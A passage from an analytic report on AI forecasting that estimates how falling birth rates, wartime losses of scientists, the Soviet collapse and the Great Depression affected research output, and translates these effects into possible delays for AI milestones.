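| South Korea | 0.72 | 52 million | 22 million in 2100 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 23 million | 12 million in 2075 |

The increase in the American population depends on immigration and longer lives. South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years, to around 0.8 children per woman, but is still among the lowest in the world.

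### From birth to the laboratory

A child born in 2026 turns 24 in 2050 and will be nearer 30 on finishing a doctorate. A rise or fall in birth rates from now on therefore cannot alter the supply of researchers much before then, but the size of the generations already in school can.

Births worldwide peaked at 146.1 million in 2012 and fell to 132.1 million in 2023, according to IFFS, a fertility organisation that publishes an atlas of the UN data. The number of people turning 24 should therefore peak around 2036 and be about a tenth lower by 2047. The UN expects the working-age population to keep growing until at least 2054 in about 100 countries. Many of these countries send few people into research today, so the number of young adults could fall in the places that now train scientists even if the world as a whole has plenty.

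China had roughly 16 to 18 million births a year between 2004 and 2016. Births then fell sharply, to 10.62 million in 2021 and 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The number of Chinese people turning 24 will therefore stay roughly steady until about 2040, then fall by more than half within nine years. A forecast that lowers China's AI research in 2030 because of its 2025 births applies the decline about two decades too early.

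The size of the working-age population is a poor guide to the number of possible researchers. At the end of 2025, 16.4 per cent of China's people were under 16 and 15.9 per cent were 65 or over, according to *国家卫健委：2025年全年出生人口792万人* (张, 2026). That leaves about 950 million people aged 16 to 64, a number that will fall as the very large generation born in the 1960s retires. But only a few per cent of that generation went to university, whereas most of the young people replacing them do, so the number of graduates can grow even as the workforce shrinks.

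South Korea has less time. Its statistics office projected in 2023 that the population aged 15 to 64 would fall from 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.6 million in 2072. The European Union's working-age population has been falling slowly since around 2010, so researchers there have already worked through about fifteen years of milder decline.

### How much research effort progress has needed

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) gives the best evidence that research needs ever more people. It divides research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an "effective" number of researchers, then compares that number with the progress they made. In the American economy as a whole, effective research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Output per researcher fell by about 5 per cent a year, halving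 every 13 years. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher has also fallen in medicine and in research on crop yields.

This result depends partly on how steady progress is defined. Bloom and colleagues expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that productivity has historically grown by roughly constant amounts instead. If so, the percentage growth rate should fall over time, and its decline is weaker evidence that ideas are running out. The objection is weaker for chips, because their density did grow exponentially and the research effort did rise 18-fold.

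The number of researchers has grown mostly because a larger share of people do research, not because the population has grown. America's population grew by around 1 per cent a year while its research effort grew by more than 4 per cent. UNESCO counted 8.85 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, about one person in 860. Their number had grown 13.7 per cent in four years, three times as fast as the population. The European Union had 23.5 per cent of them, China 21.1 per cent and the United States 16.2 per cent. A worldwide share this small supports Kortum's point that moving more people into research could make up for a falling population for decades.

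Fewer people still work at the leading AI companies. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4, and many of them were not researchers. The leading companies have grown a great deal since, but even if they employed 10,000 researchers between them, that would be roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's researchers. Companies hiring on that scale are often short of people with the right experience, but they are far from being limited by the number of people born.

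### Faster ways to change the workforce

Immigration rules can take effect within days. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, and brought it into force two days later. The United States has a lot to lose from such measures because many of its leading AI researchers took their first degree abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States. Within that group, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

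A researcher who leaves California for Beijing usually goes on doing AI research, so the world's total effort changes less than America's does. Migration therefore affects which country leads more than when a milestone arrives, though a researcher who moves from a company with abundant chips to one without will probably get less done. Immigration also matters to the American economy as a whole. In Benzell and colleagues' model, ending all immigration cuts the country's share of world output in 2100 from 14.4 to 9.2 per cent.

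Education takes four to ten years, far less than a generation. China's enrolment rate in higher education doubled from 30 per cent in 2012 to 60 per cent in 2023, which increased the supply of graduates more than any plausible baby boom could have. The rate can't double again, and even if every child born in China in 2025 went to university, there would be about a quarter fewer students than the 2016 births would supply at a 60 per cent rate. India has more room to expand, with an enrolment rate of about 28 per cent in 2021-22 and around 23 million births a year. Reaching China's rate would add about 7 million students for each year of births, nearly as many as all the children born in China in 2025. Raising quality is harder, since few universities anywhere train people to the standard that AI companies want.

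Higher pay can draw people into AI research within months. Some AI researchers received offers worth tens of millions of dollars or more in 2025, and sums like that attract people from physics, finance and other areas of software. At first, though, most of the money moves existing AI experts from one company to another.

Of these ways to increase research capacity, AI assistance is now the fastest and probably has the largest effect. Cotra estimates that it has added as much working capacity at Anthropic as about five years of hiring would if staff grew 1.6-fold a year, the rate assumed earlier for OpenAI.

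### What ageing does to the rest of the economy

Low birth rates also make a society older, which could slow AI by reducing the money and new companies it depends on. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states between 1980 and 2010. Thriving states attract young workers, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, they used only the ageing that could be predicted from each state's earlier age structure. A 10 per cent rise in the share of people aged 60 and over lowered output per person by 5.5 per cent. Two thirds of the loss came from lower productivity and one third from fewer people working. Over the whole period, ageing reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

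Slowing economic growth by 0.3 percentage points a year matters a lot to a finance ministry but has little effect on an AI timeline. After twenty years, the economy is about 6 per cent smaller. If spending on compute is 6 per cent lower as a result, and compute is by then growing only 1.25-fold a year, the loss equals about three months of growth. At today's growth rates, it would equal a couple of weeks.

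Other evidence also suggests that the drag comes mainly from having fewer workers. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* reports Fernández-Villaverde's finding that Japan has performed about as well as the United States over the past 35 years after adjusting for demography. Benzell and colleagues get a similar result from a model of 17 world regions. When they replaced the UN's 2017 population projections with those from 2024, which have 8.9 per cent fewer people in 2100, world output in 2100 was 10 per cent lower, but output per worker grew at virtually the same rate. However, their model takes the growth of basic productivity as given, so they could not test whether fewer people would produce fewer ideas. In the model, the average payroll tax needed to fund pensions roughly doubles, from 13.1 per cent of covered earnings in 2017 to 25.4 per cent in 2100, and governments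 under that pressure may well cut research budgets.

In the same model, ageing helps AI by making data centres cheaper to finance. Older people hold more savings, so capital becomes plentiful and its annual return falls from 5.9 per cent in 2017 to 1.6 per cent in 2100. If AI itself transforms production, however, demand for capital keeps returns above 6 per cent.

Ageing affects new firms more clearly. *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024) attributes about 60 per cent of the long decline in America's start-up rate to slower growth of the labour force. When fewer workers enter the market, existing firms can employ most of them, which leaves fewer for new firms. The age of the founders themselves is probably not the problem. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda, 2020), which uses American administrative records, finds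 that founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new firms were on average 45 when they started them. However, *Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) finds that Nobel laureates and great inventors became much less productive when young, probably because they had more to learn first, and did not make up for it later in life. Longer training shortens the productive part of a career, so it reduces research effort even when the number of researchers stays the same.

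Ageing also encourages automation, which works against these drags. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, and compared it with purchases of industrial robots across countries. Where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, companies installed about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, compared with an average increase of about 3 per thousand. Ageing accounted for roughly a third of the variation between countries. The result held when they predicted ageing from birth rates between the 1950s and the early 1980s, so reverse causation could not easily explain it. Ageing countries also patented more automation technology, and within the United States, areas that aged faster had more companies that install robots.

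Acemoglu and Restrepo propose that a shortage of middle-aged workers for manual production makes machines worth buying. This explanation fits factories better than AI laboratories. An ageing Germany or Japan has good reason to buy AI for its production lines, which adds to the AI industry's revenue but gives no particular reason for language models to improve faster. Benzell and colleagues found that switching between the two UN projections barely changed which regions adopted the most automated technology. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo, because they counted robots, while a region in Benzell and colleagues' model either adopts the technology or doesn't.

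### Chip factories and construction in East Asia

Labour shortages could affect AI sooner through its hardware than through its researchers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its births fell early. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population projected to nearly halve by 2075* (2026) reports the latest projection from Taiwan's National Development Council. *今年台灣新生兒估跌破10萬人 生育率全球墊底* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, says that under the same projection the population aged 15 to 64 will shrink from 15.76 million to 11.56 million by 2045, a loss of about 220,000 people, or 1.6 per cent, a year. It also quotes a Taiwanese labour scholar who says that the council's projections often miss because they assume too many births.

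The number of young people starting work matters most to a company that is expanding. Taiwan had about 216,000 births in 2004 and 167,000 in 2010, and the council estimates that it will have 94,000 in 2026. The table compares these figures with the 8,000 people that TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, planned to recruit in 2025.

| Year of birth | Births | Year they turn 22 | 8,000 recruits as a share of them |
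|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 216,000 | 2026 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 167,000 | 2032 | 4.8% |
| 2026 | 94,000 | 2048 | 8.5% |

By 2032, Taiwan will have almost a quarter fewer 22-year-olds than it has now. Many AI forecasts cover that year, and no policy on births can change the number of 22-year-olds by then. TSMC would still need to hire fewer than one in twenty of them, and it pays well enough to outbid most employers. Labour shortages will first affect its suppliers, builders and the power company, which can't pay as much. Taiwan already employs more than 800,000 migrant workers and could admit more.

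Ageing is most advanced in the construction trade. In Japan, the number of construction workers fell from nearly 7 million in the late 1990s to under 5 million in 2023, and more than a third of them are now 55 or over. Yet TSMC and its partners opened a chip factory, or fab, in Kumamoto in February 2024, less than two years after work began. In 2023, TSMC delayed the start of production at its Arizona site from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people skilled in installing the equipment. America has a younger population and a higher birth rate than Japan, but it lacked recent experience of building advanced fabs. This suggests that, over a few years, skills and the priority a project receives matter more than a country's age structure.

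Suppose labour shortages in East Asia take one percentage point a year off the growth of the world's AI compute. By the delay rule from the growth models, this would delay progress by about five days a year at today's 2.2-fold annual growth, or about 16 days a year if growth slows to 1.25-fold. A shortage severe enough to leave finished fabs idle would cause a much longer delay, but nothing in the population figures suggests one before the 2040s.

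### The size of the effect over 5, 20 and 50 years

The next table puts three demographic changes into the models of the previous section. In the first, births from 2026 onwards are 9.3 per cent below the level a forecaster expected, the same shortfall that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found in recent data. People do all the research, working from age 24 to 65, and their number would otherwise stay constant. In the second, the research workforce grows one percentage point a year more slowly than expected, and AI progress depends on compute as well as people. Compute grows fivefold a year in the 5-year case. In the longer cases, compute grows 1.25-fold a year and the research workforce grows 3 per cent a year, because present growth cannot last that long. In the third, people again do all the research, and their number immediately starts shrinking by 1 per cent a year.

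| Milestone otherwise due in | Births 9.3% lower from 2026, people only | Workforce growth 1 point lower, compute and people | Workforce shrinking 1% a year, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | no delay | 2 to 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 20 years | no delay | 2 to 5 months | 2.3 years |
| 50 years | 10 months | 5 to 12 months | 19 years |

The ranges in the middle column reflect the two weights on labour discussed earlier, 0.33 and 0.67. The figures in the first column increase more than proportionally with the shortfall. Births 30 per cent below expectations would delay the 50-year milestone by about three years.

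Over five years, the last column is far too pessimistic, because the research workforce is growing, AI already does part of its work, and the smaller generations are still at school. The estimates in the middle column, which are in days, are more accurate.

If advanced AI takes twenty years, the delay from demographic change depends on why it took that long. If compute has slowed but AI still does much of the research, demographic change adds a few months. If AI has turned out to be of little use in research, the supply of people matters much more, but the delay is still shorter than the full 2.3 years because China's student generations stay large until about 2040 and India's enrolment can still rise. A delay of up to a year seems reasonable.

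The figure of nineteen years in the bottom row applies if the number of researchers shrinks for half a century, no government or company offsets the decline by moving more people into research, and machines contribute nothing. Each condition is possible, but the last is already false at the leading companies. Birth rates are also hard to predict over such a long period. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner argues that advanced AI could lower fertility by giving people more to do besides raising children, or increase it by making children much cheaper and easier to raise. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears find no historical case of a low-fertility population that returned to replacement and stayed there. A forecaster who still puts some probability on advanced AI arriving in the 2070s should therefore assume a smaller research workforce by default for that period, and lengthen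 that part of the tail by years.

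## Historical studies: what war, expulsion and state collapse did to science

Wars and political upheavals have sometimes taken away a large share of a country's scientists, or their money and equipment, within months, whereas falling birth rates reduce the supply of researchers so slowly that governments and companies have decades to adjust. The best studies of these sudden losses compare scientists who suffered one with similar scientists who did not, which helps separate the effect of the loss from everything else happening at the time.

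Such comparisons show how far one group fell behind another, but a forecaster needs to know how much the whole field was set back, which may be much less. When the chemist Ernst Berl moved from Darmstadt to Pittsburgh after 1933, the university in Darmstadt lost all of his future research, but the world may have lost very little.

### People and buildings

In April 1933, the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, count 93 dismissals by 1941 among the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, or 17 per cent. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost most of their scientists to the dismissals while others lost none, and the bombs hit strong and weak departments alike.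 Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to measure how losing scientists and losing buildings each affected research.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its buildings. Bombed departments had caught up by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly fifty years after the dismissals.

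As Moser and colleagues summarise it, the departments went into this long decline because they later hired weaker scientists. Waldinger finds in other work that the colleagues who stayed behind were as productive as before, so they don't explain the decline. Doctoral students who lost an eminent supervisor also did worse. A department attracts the next generation through its reputation, which takes much longer to rebuild than a laboratory.

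The comparison between people and buildings comes from a time when much research needed little equipment. A mathematician could keep working in a rented room after a bomb hit the institute, and a chemist could often borrow a bench. We also can't tell from the results how long any particular discovery was delayed, since a department's lost output may have appeared under another university's name.

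### Where the expelled scientists went

Twenty-six of the dismissed chemists went on to work in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues looked for their influence in American patents, comparing 60 classes of technology in which the émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

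The émigrés might simply have chosen fields that were about to grow, so Moser and colleagues used the subjects that dismissed chemists had patented in before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with exile in mind. This raised the estimated increase from 31 to 71 per cent. The gap leaves the size of the effect rather uncertain, though its direction seems more secure. The estimate also shrinks when each class is allowed to follow its own earlier trend, and only 13 of the 26 émigrés held any of the patents.

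Most of the increase came from Americans who had never patented in any of these classes before, so the émigrés probably enlarged chemical research as a whole. But the increase took time. The émigrés received fewer than five American patents a year until 1940, then about ten a year until the early 1950s, and their American co-inventors became most active after 1940. Patenting in their fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Research that moves to another country can recover and even expand, but in chemistry this took most of a decade, which is longer than many AI forecasters now expect to wait for an Automated Coder.

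A later migration had a less happy result. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, traced 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after 1991. The 336 who went to the United States added only about 1 per cent to the number of American mathematicians, but between 1992 and 2008 they published on average 20 more papers each than the Americans already there.

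Americans whose subjects overlapped with Soviet specialities published less, and many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for this decline, so total American output hardly rose. Borjas and Doran attribute the decline to competition for a limited number of university posts and limited space in journals. New mathematics graduates were already struggling to find work, with 12 per cent of them unemployed in 1991.

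The number of chemical patents could grow as more people entered the field, but the number of mathematics professorships could not. Displaced researchers add to total progress only where their new employer has room for them. At an AI company, the limit would be compute. If fifty researchers fled a war and joined a company with a fixed supply of compute, they would have to share it with the existing staff and might spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

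### When scientists lose contact

During the First World War, most scientists in the leading countries kept their posts and laboratories but lost contact with the enemy's research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long delivery took. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* never took longer than about a month.

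Scientific contact did not resume after the war because Allied scientists organised a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues. They excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

After 1914, scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent relative to their citations to work from their own country. They went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as often as before, which suggests that they were unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it out of spite.

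Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had drawn heavily on German work. Of their citations to leading research, 32 per cent were to work from the enemy side, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who depended even more on foreign work, published about 55 per cent less than they would have if all the leading research they relied on had come from home.

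Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent, and the most productive scientists lost the most. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new ideas that later appeared in patents.

War disrupts science in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues checked whether something else could explain the gap. It remained when they compared only scientists in the same field and on the same side, when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for war deaths. The loss was about twice as large for reliance on enemies as for reliance on foreign allies. That is what we would expect if broken contact was the cause, but a difference that big would arise by chance about one time in seven. The evidence that isolation harmed research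 is good, but the exact size of the harm is less certain.

The affected scientists had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. A one-third drop in output over the twelve years to 1926 amounts to four years of lost work. However, the sample contains only scientists who already had a university post by 1914. Younger biochemists, who started their careers after journal deliveries resumed, may have done much better.

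Soviet mathematics went through a much longer isolation. From the 1930s its researchers published almost entirely at home and in Russian, and the authorities opened their letters to other countries. Soviet mathematicians remained among the best in the world, but by the late 1980s their specialities were quite different from those of American mathematicians. They published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics.

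The separation hurt American scientists mainly because they missed or repeated Soviet work. Borjas and Doran mention a radiation belt that NASA announced in 1962. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet papers had been available since 1960. The statistician Persi Diaconis found a Soviet visitor who could help with a problem that no American expert had solved in twenty years. Scientific communities this large can evidently keep advancing separately for decades, but both progress more slowly than they would together.

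### A research system without money

In 1988, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 26.6 per cent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America, according to figures in *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). When the Soviet state collapsed three years later, its scientists lost most of their funding. Some earned $7 a month or went unpaid, and laboratories ran short of supplies and sometimes of water.

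Between 1991 and 1993, Russia lost 31 per cent of its researchers in industry and 35 per cent in higher education. The more prestigious Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place, lost only 6.5 per cent. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that many leading scientists left for the West, while thousands of others gave up science. Dezhina and Graham call 1992 to 1999 the "traumatic period" of Russian science and see possible signs of recovery only from 1999.

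In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Someone with two papers is probably much like someone with three, so Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff. The grants more than doubled the publications of those who only just qualified, and kept more of them in science. The grants did more to keep people in science outside Moscow, where other jobs and sources of money were scarcer.

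More than 28,000 scientists eventually received a grant, and Ganguli (2017) finds that the effects were long-lasting. The basic grants cost about $14 million in total, which is a very cheap way to preserve a research workforce, although the result applies to scientists near the three-paper threshold and is weak evidence about leading scientists. The grants worked because the scientists were already trained and, in many subjects, could do useful research with little more than food and a desk.

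No study in this section measures how much the Soviet collapse slowed science worldwide. The collapse was a disaster for up to a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers, but chip density, the measure most relevant to AI, kept doubling about every two years through the 1990s because the companies responsible were in America, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. A similar collapse in the chip industry would have damaged computing far more, even though it would have affected far fewer scientists.

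### How war can speed research up

The United States government spent heavily on military research during the Second World War through its Office of Scientific Research and Development. The office paid universities and companies to work on problems such as radar and the mass production of penicillin. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar, opened in late 1940 and grew to nearly 4,000 people within five years.

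Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on all the inventions the office funded. Its contracts led to clusters of technology companies across the country, with more patents, new firms and jobs in the fields it had supported, and these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this to the advantages of being near others in the same field and to self-reinforcing growth. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the office had funded.

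This evidence compares places and technologies that got more wartime money with those that got less, so it can't show how much other research the war displaced. Some displacement is likely, since the average output of the university scientists studied by Iaria and colleagues fell during the First World War, while governments put many of the best chemists to work on weapons. War probably speeds up the subjects a government wants and slows down most of the others.

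The atomic bomb shows how large the acceleration can be. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Several of the leading scientists, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, were refugees from Europe. The scientists Germany lost helped the United States move faster once the American government had supplied money, uranium and factories.

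The United States could do this because it was far from the fighting and made most of what it needed. It also had workers and factories to spare after the Great Depression. A country under bombardment or blockade would find it much harder to expand research, even if its government badly wanted the results.

### Stagnation over centuries

Economists have tested whether progress depends on population by studying societies that stopped advancing for far longer than any modern war has lasted. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. This is the earlier idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Better technology then feeds more people, who invent more technology.

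Population should therefore grow faster as it gets larger. Kremer finds this pattern over most of human history. World population grew by less than 0.01 per cent a year around 10,000 BC, when there were about 4 million people, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, when there were more than 3 billion. The pattern has not held since, because richer people have fewer children.

Disasters interrupted this growth without ending it. In Kremer's figures, the world's population was 360 million in 1200 and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Over the next century it grew by 0.19 per cent a year, compared with 0.12 per cent in the twelfth century. These population estimates are rough, and population is only a rough guide to technology, but they suggest that the underlying knowledge survived.

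Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, creating something closer to an experiment. Kremer's ranking of their technology in 1500, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, follows their size: Europe, Asia and Africa first, then the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. According to Diamond's *How to Get Rich*, about 4,000 Tasmanians lived without outside contact for 10,000 years. The 200 people on nearby Flinders Island died out long before Europeans arrived.

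The ranking fits the theory, but four or five regions are very few cases, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Diamond stresses contact as well as population size, since most societies get most of their technology from their neighbours. Kremer makes a similar point about Belgium, which is rich because it uses inventions from everywhere. The population that matters is that of the whole group sharing ideas, so a single country can shrink without falling behind.

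Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers an explanation for how Tasmanians could have lost skills they once had, such as making bone tools. Suppose that everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky or clever learners do better. With more learners, the best of them is more likely to surpass the teacher. Henrich writes the change in average skill from one generation to the next as:

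change in skill = −α + β · (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the idea production function.) Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain a skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 1,700 people if α is eight times β, and about 4,600 if it is nine times β. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the skill at the first ratio and gradually lose it at the second, and nobody has measured α or β for Tasmanian toolmaking. Tasmania's population before colonisation is also uncertain, with nineteenth-century guesses ranging from 2,000 to 20,000.

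Critics also doubt that the losses were a failure. Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers make complicated tools when their food supply is risky, and that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited their conditions. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found that population size does not reliably predict the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools, and questioned whether people learn from the single best expert. However, Kline and Boyd (2010) found that larger and better connected island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools. Henrich's mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it.

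The mechanism depends on people copying one another imperfectly. Computers copy trained models and programs exactly, so a shrinking AI field might stop improving without losing what it had. Making advanced chips is more vulnerable, because much of the skill comes from engineers' experience and is hard to write down.

The decline of science in the medieval Islamic world had little to do with population size. *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney, 2016) uses library catalogues to trace the share of books on scientific subjects. The share began to fall well before the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, so the invasion is a poor explanation. Chaney thinks the evidence better fits a change in institutions, in which religious leaders gained political power and had reasons to discourage independent inquiry.

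The share of books on science is an imperfect measure, since it can fall when people write more about religion and just as much about science. Historians such as George Saliba point out that Islamic astronomy produced some of its most original work after 1258. The Mongol ruler who took Baghdad that year paid for a major observatory at Maragha the next. Still, if Chaney is right, a society can lose its scientific lead for centuries without losing its people or its buildings, because talented people no longer gain much from doing research. That is a reason to allow for long stagnation in a forecast that runs to the end of the century, but it hardly matters for a five-year forecast, because institutional changes of this kind took generations.

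### How well these cases apply to AI

The table sorts the modern losses by what scientists were deprived of and whether others could continue the work.

| What was lost | Size of the effect | How long it lasted | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: dismissals in Germany (Waldinger) | 0.2 standard deviations for each 10% of staff | Until at least 1980 | Partly to Britain and America |
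| Buildings: bombing in Germany (Waldinger) | 0.05 standard deviations for each 10% of buildings | Less than 20 years | Mostly stayed in place |
| Exchange: war and boycott after 1914 (Iaria and colleagues) | A third of output for American biochemists | Past 1930 for established scientists | Rivals made the discoveries, but the news arrived late |
| Funding: Soviet collapse (Ganguli) | 31% of researchers in Russian industry within two years | Most of a decade | Some went abroad, many left science |

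In AI, losing equipment probably harms research more than losing people, the reverse of the historical pattern. With Ho and Whitfill's weights of about two thirds for compute and one third for labour, losing 10 per cent of researchers reduces research effort by 3.4 per cent, while losing 10 per cent of chips reduces it by 6.8 per cent. Losing chips also means smaller training runs and fewer AI assistants, so the real gap is wider.

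If the leading companies lost 17 per cent of their researchers, the same share that German chemistry lost, research effort would fall by about 6 per cent. In the model with compute, better algorithms account for roughly half of progress, so milestones would slip by about 11 days for each year that the posts stayed empty. The delay would be longer if exceptional researchers left. If those who left had been doing half of the useful human work, it would be about five weeks for each year.

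A fifty-year decline also seems unlikely for an AI company that loses staff. German departments fell behind because they could no longer attract or train good scientists, while an AI company can raise pay, hire from its rivals and keep using the models and code that its former staff built. As AI takes over more of the research, a company will lose less knowledge when people leave.

How quickly equipment can be replaced depends on what is destroyed. A bombed data centre resembles a bombed university building, since other sites can do its work and builders know how to replace it. A chip factory is harder to replace because it depends on specialised machines and on engineers who know how to run them. Its destruction would combine the losses of equipment and expertise that Waldinger could study separately.

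Because AI is concentrated in a few companies, one event can more easily hit most of the field, but the work can also move more easily. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and already had the chips they would need. Most of a leading laboratory could have moved within weeks, whereas émigré chemists needed years to re-establish themselves. A move to a country without large data centres would be much slower.

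A break in scientific exchange would probably hurt the leading AI companies less than the 1914 break hurt biochemists. These companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, and several are in the same American city, so a war between the United States and China wouldn't separate them. Developers who rely on learning from the leaders would suffer more, so the break would affect who comes second more than when the first company reaches a milestone.

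AI differs most from Soviet science in how much money it needs. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $14 million that helped to keep 28,000 scientists at work would have covered about three hours of that spending. Emergency grants could support AI researchers through a crisis, but they couldn't pay for data centres to keep growing.

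A government at war could still speed up AI if it saw a military advantage in doing so. It would need to order only a few companies to move chips from serving customers to research. Under the delay rule, doubling the compute available for research and training would bring milestones forward by about five months at today's fivefold growth. The companies would lose revenue, and the gain would disappear if the war also halved compute. Forecasts that include a major war should therefore allow some chance that it makes advanced AI arrive sooner, mainly for wars that do not disrupt the chip supply.

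## Recessions and credit crises: what they do to research and to AI investment

The Great Depression is a good test of how a severe financial crisis affects research without war or state collapse. In the early 1930s, almost a third of American banks suspended business and output fell by 26 per cent. Inventors lost much of their funding, but the government, universities and laboratories kept working.

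### Fewer patents, faster progress

*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) reports that patents filed by independent inventors, who worked outside companies, fell by 41 per cent, from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s. Companies' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000, so the total fell by only about 20 per cent. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*, company patents did fall at first, but much less than those of independent inventors.

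The economist Alexander Field nevertheless called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Field (2003) estimated that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 2.3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) measured workers' skills more carefully, found slower growth and rejected his claim. But even ordinary growth would be surprising after such a collapse.

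Patents could fall while productivity rose because productivity depends on the inventions people use, many of which dated from the 1920s, and on public works such as new roads. Many of the missing patents were also of little value. An earlier version of *Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, found that inventors filed fewer patents but found no observable change in the number of later citations. Meanwhile, research was moving into companies. Surveys that Field cites counted about 6,300 scientists and engineers in American industrial laboratories in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940.

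Babina and colleagues estimated the banking crisis's effect on independent patenting by comparing counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties where none did. Patenting had followed parallel trends in the two groups before the crisis. Afterwards it fell 13 per cent more in the counties with suspensions, and the gap lasted 70 years. The comparison cannot measure losses that every county shared.

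Independent inventors rarely borrowed from banks and relied instead on wealthy people nearby, so a bank failure probably meant that local investors had lost money too. Other measures of lost local capital also predicted the fall in patents, while unemployment and retail sales did not, which suggests that the shortage of funding mattered more than weak demand. New companies did as badly as the independent inventors, but large companies in the same counties increased their patenting relative to large companies elsewhere, partly by employing the young, inexperienced inventors who could no longer work alone.

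Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that companies with their own laboratories produced fewer and less important patents in counties with more bank failures, mainly in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national loss was small because many laboratories were in counties with sounder banks or in industries that needed less capital.

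Today's AI developers resemble, in staff and organisation, the companies that survived the Depression well, but they need far more outside money. They are probably most like the laboratories in Nanda and Nicholas's study that needed a lot of capital.

### Research budgets and equipment budgets

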